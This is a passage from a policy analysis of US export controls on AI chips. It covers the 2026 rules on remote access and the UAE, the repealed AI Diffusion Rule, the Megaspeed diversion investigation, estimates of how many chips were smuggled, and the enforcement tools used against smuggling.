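**Existing data centres.** Operators that already supplied more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they must stop or "face future export restrictions". The wording reflects the weakness of hardware controls, since BIS cannot easily forbid the service itself but can cut off the operator's next delivery of chips. Officials can take 90 days to review an ordinary application, and companies that sell mainly to China reported a median wait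 of 210 days in the CSIS survey. An operator that applied on the first day could therefore still miss the deadline. Morrison Foerster add that the rule makes "contestable" statements about whether some earlier deployments were legal, which gives operators another reason to worry.

The new licence requirement for five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) applies whatever the customer plans to do with the chips. American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Amazon could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would need one. The exemption does not cover the separate control on data centres with Chinese customers, so Amazon would still need a licence if it planned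 to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five, and under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and new licence requirements. Singapore's ministries responded cautiously, saying they were consulting affected companies and "do not condone" the use of ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026).

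### Who wrote the November rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that its rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

The announcement gives no reason for this arrangement. It came after many of the bureau's licensing and rulemaking staff had left. The White House may have wanted a rule sooner than the bureau could produce one, or a stricter rule than the bureau's leaders favoured. The bureau's officials must now explain and apply thresholds that other people chose. The rule is already in force, though the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

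### First reactions from sellers

Sellers have gone further than the rule requires. Companies selling Nvidia chips were refusing to supply cloud providers that would rent any of the capacity to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia itself had earlier limited such rentals to half of a provider's chips. Nanos and colleagues cite South Korean press reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, and that banks had put loans for related projects on hold.

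The sellers' caution is understandable. A cloud provider that rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company today can add another 300 next year, and a seller who had reason to expect this may have broken the law. Because refusing is simpler, a threshold meant to leave small customers alone is, for now, working much like a ban. This effect will not appear in the official licence figures because nobody applies.

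### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model has less world knowledge than the leading closed models and attributed this to less computing in training. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that meeting customers' demand took up most of his team's computing power, while American companies put far more into research. These developers have an interest in getting more chips and could use a shortage to excuse a weaker model, but companies don't usually publicize their products' shortcomings, and the two accounts agree.

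The gap between Chinese and American models is harder to interpret. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The controls may have slowed Chinese companies down, or the companies may have been behind anyway, because nobody can observe how good their models would be if they had bought as many chips as they wanted. The estimate does count against stronger claims on both sides, because the controls have not stopped Chinese companies from following closely or, so far, provoked them into taking the lead.

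They also provide little evidence of what a fully enforced control would do. Nanos and colleagues estimate that Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts reached China despite the restrictions. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is between 750,000 and a million chips. Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them, so the gap suggests that servers arrive through other countries. The gap includes ordinary servers, which need no licence, but the servers passing through Indonesia and Malaysia had an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, about what a server full of AI chips costs.

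The price is good evidence that many of these machines contained AI chips. The new H200 licences cover only exports from the United States, so they are unlikely to explain these machines. The total of 1.5 gigawatts is less certain because it is based partly on private data that the firm sells to subscribers.

Chinese developers still complain of a shortage, despite so much leakage and the availability of rented chips abroad. The most likely explanation is that the controls have made computing scarcer and more expensive for them without cutting it off, while American companies have been buying on a much larger scale. Whether the November rule changes this depends on how much Chinese companies relied on renting. As of 5 December 2026, the rule had been in force for only 16 days.

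### Chinese chipmaking and lost American sales

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for years that the controls help Chinese chipmakers. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years. On this view, every chip that Nvidia is barred from selling becomes an order for Huawei, which uses the money to improve its products, while Chinese programmers learn to write software for Huawei's chips and may never return to Nvidia's.

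Huang's argument has some merit, although he has billions of dollars at stake. Before 2022, a Chinese AI company had little reason to buy a slower chip with worse software from a domestic supplier. Now it has one, because the US government might ban its next order from Nvidia.

How much this matters depends on whether Chinese chipmakers lack customers or factories. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If Huawei was selling everything it could produce, extra demand would have raised its prices and profits but not its output in the short term. The restrictions on chipmaking machines would then have hurt Huawei more than the chip controls helped it. In that situation, selling H200s to China adds to the country's computing power and takes few sales from Huawei.

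Huang's case is stronger over a longer period, because profits and guaranteed customers help chipmakers fund new factories. But China was already spending heavily on its own chip industry before October 2022, and its government is unlikely to have stopped if Nvidia had remained free to sell. The government has tried to steer companies away from Nvidia's chips even when Washington allows the sale, which also suggests it would have kept building up the domestic industry.

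The direct cost to American companies is clearest for the H20. Nvidia had built up large stocks for China that few other customers wanted, and it took a $4.5 billion charge when the US government imposed the licence requirement in April 2025. The loss is smaller for a chip that customers elsewhere also want, because when Nvidia cannot make enough to meet demand, it can sell chips barred from China to those customers at a similar price. The January rule's conditions on American supply are based on that kind of shortage.

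The November rule will show how easily other buyers can replace the lost demand. Stan reports that thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips, many first meant for data centres serving Chinese firms, have gone up for sale since the rule took effect. Asian data-centre operators are looking for American customers, and B300 rental prices have fallen by about 7 per cent in a month.

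## The AI Diffusion Rule and the country deals that replaced it

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into three tiers and would have capped AI chip sales to the middle tier, which included most countries. It also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and has since made deals with individual countries, mainly in the Gulf.

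### Three tiers of countries

Before the rule, buyers in most countries could import American AI chips without a licence. The rule required a licence for every destination and then made it easy or hard to get, depending on the country. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), an alert from the law firm, describes the tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Sales of AI chips |
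|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom | Almost unrestricted |
| Middle | Most of the world, including Switzerland, Poland, Israel, Singapore and Saudi Arabia | Licences usually granted up to a national cap and refused above it |
| Bottom | China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | Licences usually refused |

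A buyer's tier depended on its headquarters as well as its location, so a Swiss bank equipping a data centre in Frankfurt did not get the same terms as a German one. BIS said the top-tier governments had taken measures against diversion. The tiers split the European Union, whose members trade with one another without customs checks. Ten members were in the top tier and 16 in the middle, while Cyprus was in the bottom tier because it was on the American list of embargoed countries.

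Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) infers that the US government wanted to keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States and trusted countries, and wanted other countries to depend on American AI infrastructure before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative.

### One country's allowance

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, buyers in Switzerland could have obtained chips in several ways. The limits are in total processing performance (TPP), with Nvidia H100s for comparison. The figures come from Gibson Dunn and from the legal text archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

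| Route | Limit | In H100s | Counts towards the national cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 | About 49,900 | Yes |
| The same, if the Swiss government gave Washington assurances | Up to 1.58 billion TPP | About 99,800 | Yes |
| Small purchases without a licence | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,699 | No |
| A Swiss data centre whose owner BIS had approved in advance | A separate limit for each company | Varies | No |
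| A top-tier cloud company that BIS had approved in advance | 7 per cent of the company's AI computing power worldwide | 70,000, if it had a million | No |

The national cap was looser than it looked because licence-free purchases did not count towards it. Ten unrelated Swiss companies that each bought the full licence-free amount for three years would have received 807 million TPP in total, more than the cap of 790 million. The cap would mainly have affected middle-tier companies that wanted large data centres of their own and did not have advance approval. It would also have tightened as chips improved, since 790 million TPP equals only about 21,900 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

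### Validated end users

In October 2024, BIS opened its list of validated end users, or pre-approved foreign buyers, to data centres. The Diffusion Rule then created two kinds of approval for data centres. A company headquartered in a top-tier country could apply for a universal approval, which covered its data centres everywhere outside the bottom tier. Other companies, except those from bottom-tier countries, could apply for a national approval, which covered one country at a time.

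Universal approval limited where a company could put its chips. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could put no more than 250,000 outside the top tier. Gibson Dunn found no precedent for such a requirement in US export rules. National approvals instead had quarterly limits, which BIS set to stay about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need.

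The rule also set security standards for operators. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists requirements on ownership, staff, suppliers and cybersecurity, including FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for unclassified data in commercial clouds. Approved operators would have had to keep records, report to BIS and undergo audits. In return, their chips would not have counted towards the national cap. This would have given a cloud company in a country with weak export controls a commercial reason to protect its chips, whatever its government did.

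The licence-free route for small purchases had much weaker safeguards. The buyer signed a statement that it had not exceeded its annual limit, and the seller sent BIS a copy within 30 days of the export. Sellers had to notify BIS beforehand only if a shipment exceeded 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. The limit applied to a buyer's ultimate parent company, but a smuggler could have set up several companies with hidden owners, each able to buy up to 1,699 H100s a year.

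### The control on model weights

Control-list entry 4E091 covered the unpublished weights of AI models trained with 10^26 or more arithmetic operations. BIS considered the amount of computing used in training a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. The 49,900 H100s in Switzerland's basic allowance could perform 10^26 operations in about two months at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

BIS would normally have refused a licence to send such weights to any company from outside the top tier. Top-tier companies could store the weights without a licence anywhere outside the bottom tier if the facility met specified security standards. The deemed-export rule did not apply to these companies' permanent employees, so a Chinese engineer at an American AI company could still work with the weights.

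The entry excluded published weights. A developer that could not get a licence to sell its weights to one company in Brazil could therefore have posted them online for everyone, including users in China. Published models also raised the threshold for closed ones. If an open model performed as well as a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, developers no longer needed a licence to export closed models trained with less than that. This avoided restricting exports of models when foreigners could already download equally good ones, but it also meant that any company, even a Chinese one, could loosen the American control by publishing a strong model.

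Weights are much harder to control than chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can send abroad in about 13 minutes. The sender keeps the original, and nobody can count or recall the copies. A licence requirement also doesn't stop theft, so the entry's most useful part was probably its storage conditions, which would have made lawful holders guard the weights better.

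BIS also claimed authority over models trained abroad on controlled chips. A French company that trained a large closed model in Paris on Nvidia hardware would have needed an American licence to give the weights to a Brazilian bank. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce this, because it was unclear how foreign developers would learn of the rule or whether they would obey it. The control did not cover customers who used a model over the internet, since they received its answers rather than its weights.

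Companies were due to comply with 4E091, the licence requirement for model weights, from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, so the requirement remained law but went unenforced until the November 2026 rule deleted the entry. Unpublished American weights should still fall under the general prohibitions on sales to dangerous users or for dangerous uses. No government appears to have a standing licensing system for model weights or for foreign access to the strongest models.

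In June 2026, however, Washington restricted Anthropic's newest Claude models for several weeks because of cybersecurity concerns, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Digital Journal's *US govt lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says* (2026) reported that the government allowed a small group of American cybersecurity firms to use one of the models, Mythos 5, a few days before lifting the restrictions. Companies also limit access themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. A company can end such a limit whenever it likes, and its rivals need not adopt one.

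### For and against the rule

The case for worldwide licensing was that Chinese companies had got around the earlier controls by buying chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was needed and by renting computing power abroad. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* adds that data-centre operators build where electricity is cheap and governments offer incentives, and that some of these places may be hard to protect from Chinese influence. Under the rule, BIS would have known about most large data centres before the chips arrived.

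Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) urged the new administration to keep and strengthen the rule, partly to reduce chip smuggling. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it stood to gain from limits on their computing power.

Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) argued that limits on about 150 countries would reduce demand for American chips and encourage those countries to buy elsewhere. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) also expected the rule to backfire, and objected to a world order in which a few countries would dominate the rest. The prediction that countries would buy elsewhere was weak in the short term, because Huawei, the most obvious alternative, had limited production and plenty of customers in China. Over ten years, though, a government that expects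 Washington to ration its supply of American chips has good reason to pay for an alternative.

The identical caps were harder to defend, because India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had the same basic allowance as Switzerland, with about nine million. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, found the allocation method ambiguous and pointed out that countries wanting a larger allowance would have to align their policies with Washington's. The rule also imposed paperwork and uncertainty on many buyers whom nobody suspected of helping China.

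### How the rule ended

Gibson Dunn expected the Trump administration to keep much of the rule because it served aims the president had endorsed. But American companies and allied governments protested, and on 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would not enforce the rule. The department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and harmed relations with other countries, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). It promised a "much simpler" replacement, as quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

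The Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect for another 18 months. During that time, a company that sold 5,000 H100s to a Swiss buyer without a licence would have been breaking the law, with only a press release to rely on for protection. At Senator Warren's request, GAO, the congressional audit office, examined the announcement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce argued that it had only begun repealing the rule. GAO agreed that the repeal was not final, but concluded in May 2026 that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

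BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Reuters saw a document showing that officials had considered allowing exports of 200,000 chips or more only if the foreign country invested in American data centres or gave security guarantees. The November 2026 rule repealed the tiers and caps and replaced them with the narrower controls on data centres and on five named countries.

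### The Gulf agreements and the export programme

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have the money and energy for large data centres, but they needed American licences for AI chips even before the Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, the month the administration abandoned the rule, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership with the United States that November.

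In the same month, the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Even if each chip had only the TPP of the older B200, each company's allotment would be about 1.26 billion TPP, compared with the Diffusion Rule's basic allowance of 790 million for a whole country over three years.

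BIS went further for the UAE on 10 July 2026 with a rule published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It moved the UAE into a group of favoured destinations, although the country belongs to none of the four multilateral regimes, and listed the users there that can receive AI chips without a licence:

| Approved users in the UAE | Conditions |
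|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No expiry date; state-owned companies are not included |
| G42 and Core42, an Emirati cloud company | Approval ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise; they must apply again if they have not become US companies by then |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No expiry date |

Government agencies and the eight American companies can also receive some military and other sensitive items under a licence exception. BIS said it would look favourably on chip licences involving MGX, an Emirati investment company. It justified the change by citing the two countries' military cooperation, the UAE's export controls and Emirati investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States.

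Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, have no stated role.

The approvals do not override the prohibitions on particular users and uses. G42 would still need a licence under the November 2026 rule if it planned to use new chips in a data centre that rented more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE to check on sensitive goods.

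The administration's wider programme to promote American AI includes its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which calls for exporting the "full AI technology stack" of hardware, models, software, applications and standards to countries that join an American "AI alliance", according to Miller & Chevalier. An executive order that month directed the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose such packages, and federal agencies to help finance them. The programme can help a company find foreign customers, but its exports must still comply with export controls, including any licence requirement. A package is convenient for the buyer but may make it harder to change suppliers later.

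### Tiers or individual deals

The AI Diffusion Rule and the country deals that replaced it can both cover most of the world's supply of advanced AI chips, because both rely on American control over chips made abroad. They differ more in how buyers find out what they can buy and on what terms.

The Diffusion Rule set out every country's basic allowance for three years, and companies could read the conditions before choosing a site. Buyers outside the Gulf now have no such figures and can only guess what the US government would want in return for a deal. The published allowances gave buyers little certainty in practice, though, because the government abandoned them within four months. A Malaysian data-centre company could have planned around a national cap in January 2025, learned in May that there was no cap, and found in November 2026 that it needed a licence. The UAE's approved companies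 have clearer rights for now, although G42 does not know what will happen after April 2027.

Making separate deals gives the US leverage because it lets a negotiator ask each country for what it is best able to give. The UAE had money to invest and military cooperation to offer, and the expiry date gives G42 a reason to become an American company. The Diffusion Rule offered every middle-tier government the same terms, up to double the allowance in return for assurances. That may have been too little for a country planning a very large data centre. But a government known to make exceptions will face requests for more. Saudi officials can now ask for the terms the UAE received, and an administration that wants to announce large sales is in a weak position to refuse.

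The Diffusion Rule had stronger security conditions, at least on paper. Its standards for approved operators were public and applied in every country, so outside experts could criticise them and customers could check whether a company had promised to follow them. The UAE rule sets no cap on chips and no comparable standard for data centres. Inspectors can, however, watch a few large Emirati sites more closely than thousands of buyers across 150 countries. The two governments may also have agreed on strict terms in private, but nobody outside them can tell how strict those terms are.

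**Favouritism.** In a July 2026 letter to the Commerce Department, published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren pointed out that G42 gained licence-free access to chips after Emirati officials and entities had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the Trump family's cryptocurrency ventures. She also cited reported concerns that sensitive technology could pass from the UAE to China. The sequence does not prove that the investments bought the approval. The United States was already building closer ties with the UAE under Biden, naming it a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, but those ties do not explain why BIS approved these particular companies.

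The tiers also involved political choices, such as putting Spain in the top tier and Portugal in the middle. But to favour one middle-tier company, an official would have had to approve it against published standards or change a rule that applied to many others, whereas with a list of names the official only has to add the company. The UAE rule directs BIS to consider an applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record", but it sets no minimum for either.

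## Enforcing chip controls abroad: the Megaspeed investigation

Once a server has left the United States, US officials depend on the seller, the buyer and a foreign government to locate it. All three have been involved in the case of Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based cloud company that reportedly bought about $2 billion of Nvidia hardware. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether the company diverted AI chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls. Prosecutors had charged neither Megaspeed nor Nvidia by 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

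### Two investigations of one company

Most of the dates below come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026) and the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

| Date | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity | |
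| February 2025 | | Police and customs start their own investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; BIS agents visit the company on 24 June | Police interview Megaspeed's chief executive on the day of the visit |
| July 2025 | | Officials ask for US help in getting information from the server maker Supermicro |
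| February 2026 | | Police find too little evidence that the former chief executive committed an offence over the declarations, but warn her for giving them inaccurate information |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS files a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List | |

The Justice Department took over the lead after the June visit and is conducting a criminal investigation. Singapore's prime minister said on 24 November that his country's investigation was also continuing, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

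The two governments describe their cooperation differently. The US statement says BIS agents visited Megaspeed together with Singaporean law enforcement. Singapore calls the visit a voluntary check by BIS and says it first learned of American interest in the company that day, although Commerce had opened its case in 2024. Singapore also says that Supermicro cooperated only to a limited extent, and that the Justice Department and the FBI have helped little despite repeated requests since September 2025. The US statement, issued five days later, does not address this complaint.

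Singapore and the United States are also enforcing different laws. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its police are investigating whether companies made false declarations. The servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police want to know whether they then went somewhere else. A company that broke an American rule without lying to anyone in Singapore might have committed no offence there.

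Singapore has used its fraud laws in other cases involving servers. It charged three men in February 2025 after what Fortune (2025) called an anonymous tip-off. By July 2026 it had charged four people and four companies and seized or frozen assets worth more than 56 million Singapore dollars, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). Some of the offences carry up to 20 years in prison.

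### What investigators would have to prove

Whether Megaspeed needed American licences depends largely on who owned it and where the chips went. Since November 2023, a company with a Chinese ultimate parent has needed a licence for AI servers wherever it puts them. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, called Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government (Cotton, 2025). According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia said that Megaspeed's owner was based outside China, that it had no Chinese shareholders and that Nvidia's checks had found no sign of diversion. Former US officials told The New York Times that Megaspeed's links to China should have ruled out the sales.

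The Entity List rule lists "7Road International" as an alias of two Megaspeed companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). This supports the claim that Megaspeed was connected to 7Road, but does not show who owned Megaspeed when it bought the chips. If its owners were not Chinese and the servers stayed in South-East Asia, it could generally have rented them lawfully to Chinese customers until the November 2026 rule. Evidence that Chinese companies used its chips would therefore not by itself prove a violation.

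BIS could list Megaspeed without settling these questions. It cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or would become involved in diversion, and the rule does not say that any diversion occurred. The companies now need a licence for everything subject to US export rules, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the listing, so the main effect is to warn off other suppliers. The listing does not recover chips that Megaspeed already has.

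### Did the Commerce Department act too slowly?

Some former Commerce officials say the department under Secretary Howard Lutnick failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, accused the department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite warnings from other agencies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reported that she also objected to the department suspending its own inquiry when the Justice Department asked for the case.

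The joint statement responds that Commerce found the suspicious activity itself, asked Nvidia for records and inspected the company before Justice took the lead. It also says prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the current administration.

The risk of interfering with the criminal investigation doesn't explain why BIS waited so long to list Megaspeed. Regulators commonly pause their inquiries during a criminal case for that reason, but BIS could have listed the company without proving a crime, and it eventually did so while the criminal investigation was still open. There was also little secrecy left to protect, since Megaspeed had known of the American interest since June 2025 and The New York Times' *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* had made the inquiry public that October. Officials may have had other reasons to wait, such as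 doubts about the evidence.

Internal records could help explain the delay. The senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees asked Lutnick to provide documents by 1 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). They want to know whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether anyone halted the inquiry. Nvidia's general counsel has reportedly said that a senior official authorised his approach to Commerce in August 2025. The joint statement alleges no wrongdoing by Nvidia or by Commerce officials. In a separate letter on 12 November, senators urged Commerce to address smuggling, remote access and the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

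### Inspections and the people who do them

BIS can inspect a foreign buyer before deciding on a licence application and after the item ships. In a pre-licence check, an officer visits the buyer to see whether the company exists and could plausibly use the item. In a post-shipment verification, the officer checks that the item arrived and that the buyer is using it as promised. Export control officers posted at US embassies do much of this work, and agents sent from the United States do some of the rest.

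A visit can reveal a large diversion if the officer chooses what to inspect. Suppose a data centre should have 1,000 servers and 50 are missing. An officer who asks to see 20 servers, chosen at random by serial number, has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. With 60 servers, the chance rises to about 96 per cent. But the officer has to visit the right site. BIS checked Megaspeed in Singapore, while the servers under investigation had gone on to Malaysia, so that check could not account for them. Megaspeed says it cooperated with BIS "inspections", in the plural, so there may have been others. It has also hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A full count would be more thorough than a sample, but less independent than a BIS inspection because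 Megaspeed is paying for it.

American officers have no police powers abroad and need the host government's consent to carry out checks. A policy adopted in October 2022 gave BIS some leverage over governments that withhold it. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which restricts what exporters may send it without a licence. After another 60 days, BIS can move the buyer to the Entity List. Host governments can also impose their own controls. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require 30 days' notice and a permit for exports and transshipments of American AI chips, which gave its customs officers a legal reason to stop such a shipment.

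BIS completed more than 1,500 checks worldwide in 2023, or about one for every 25 licence applications it processed. Many checks concerned goods that had not needed a licence, so it checked a smaller share of licensed sales. BIS had roughly a dozen export control officers abroad in 2024, and one officer covered South-East Asia and Australasia in 2025.

These numbers should grow. Miller & Chevalier report that BIS received $44 million more for enforcement and the protection of sensitive technology in fiscal 2026, and began hiring agents and overseas officers. That increase and the 23 per cent rise in the bureau's overall funding imply a total budget of roughly $235 million. For fiscal 2027 BIS has asked for another $215 million, which would bring the total to about $450 million, more than double the enforcement team and add specialised engineers. More inspectors would help, but in the Megaspeed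 case the obstacles also included a supplier's records and poor communication between two governments.

### What sellers have to find out

Sellers often have better information than inspectors, because they negotiate with the buyer and provide support after the sale. US rules hold a company responsible if it ignores warning signs, such as a new firm ordering far more servers than it has space for. A January 2025 rule that is still in force also introduced a form for vetting customers in the chip supply chain.

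Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through server makers, distributors and cloud companies, so it often doesn't deal with the final user. Tom's Hardware points out that this makes it harder to apply rules that depend on where a chip ends up. Nvidia can ask these intermediaries to check. Fortune cites a December 2024 report that Nvidia had asked Supermicro and Dell to confirm that customers in South-East Asia still had their servers. But every company in the chain earns money from the sale and may be reluctant to check thoroughly.

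### How many chips have reached China?

No official count of diverted AI chips exists, and the public estimates measure different things.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, used press reports and other public evidence to estimate diversion in 2024. The Financial Times examined sales contracts and company filings and interviewed people in the trade for a three-month period in 2025. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis combined trade statistics with private data. According to EconoTimes, the Korean broadcaster YTN cited other news organisations in giving a figure for a single network linked to Megaspeed's former chief executive. That figure is an allegation that no court has tested.

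| Estimate | Period | Original figure | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of 140,000 | The same |
| Financial Times | Three months of 2025 | At least $1 billion | 16,000 |
| Nanos and colleagues | Total despite the restrictions | More than 1.5 gigawatts | 750,000 to 1 million |
| YTN | One alleged network | At least $7.5 billion | 130,000 to 170,000 |

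The conversion for the Financial Times uses the newspaper's reported price for a rack of eight B200 chips in China, about $489,000. The conversion for YTN uses the average price of servers in the trade data, $350,000 to $450,000. Both conversions are rough because prices vary by chip.

The estimates overlap, so adding them would count some chips twice. The CNAS range is wide because it rests on scattered reports of a trade that people try to hide. The Financial Times figure is a minimum for a short period, since it covers only deals its reporters could trace. Even at the lower estimates, the trade is too large for occasional inspections to stop. The number of prosecutions is a poor measure of how much smuggling takes place, because it also rises when investigators work harder.

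### Chips that report their location

A chip could help by proving where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the right answer within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Mainland China is nearly twice as far, so the chip cannot be there.

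A slow answer proves much less, because a busy network can delay the signal from a nearby chip. The method therefore works best when honest owners use it to show that their chips are where they should be, and inspectors visit the owners who cannot. It would have been useful for the servers that went to Malaysia. But it cannot show who is using a chip, so it would not detect a Chinese customer renting a server over the internet.

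Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software of this type for customers. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had recommended exploring the idea. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia that same month over suspected security risks in the H20, citing American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. Location checks could hurt sales, because foreign buyers may fear that an American company could also switch off a chip that reports to it.

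Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate in May 2025, and members of the House introduced a companion bill. As introduced, the act would require advanced chips to be equipped with location verification before export, starting six months after enactment. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. Both bills went to committee and will lapse if they have not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

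### Three settlements

Miller & Chevalier describe three recent cases against large companies. None concerned smuggled AI chips, but they show what BIS expects companies to know.

| Company | Date | Amount | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence, which makes chip-design software | July 2025 | $140 million | It supplied a customer that was an alias of a Chinese military university on the Entity List |
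| Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines | February 2026 | About $252 million | It sent machines from South Korea without the required licences |
| Bosch, a German engineering group | June 2026 | About $36 million | Two subsidiaries supplied sensors and software to Huawei without US licences |

Cadence had enough information to act sooner. BIS said the company had "reason to know" who its customer was. Cadence's lawyers spotted the warning signs and worked to end the relationship, but the company kept exporting to an organisation associated with the customer. Cadence admitted 61 violations and pleaded guilty to a criminal charge. A company therefore has to pass what its lawyers learn to the people who ship its products, and also check the customer's associates.

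Applied Materials moved some assembly and testing to South Korea after the US government put a customer on the Entity List. Its compliance staff wrongly decided that this made the machines foreign products, using a test from import law that does not appear in the export rules. BIS treated the machines as American products and imposed the largest penalty the law allowed, twice the value of the sales, which implies that the sales were worth about $126 million.

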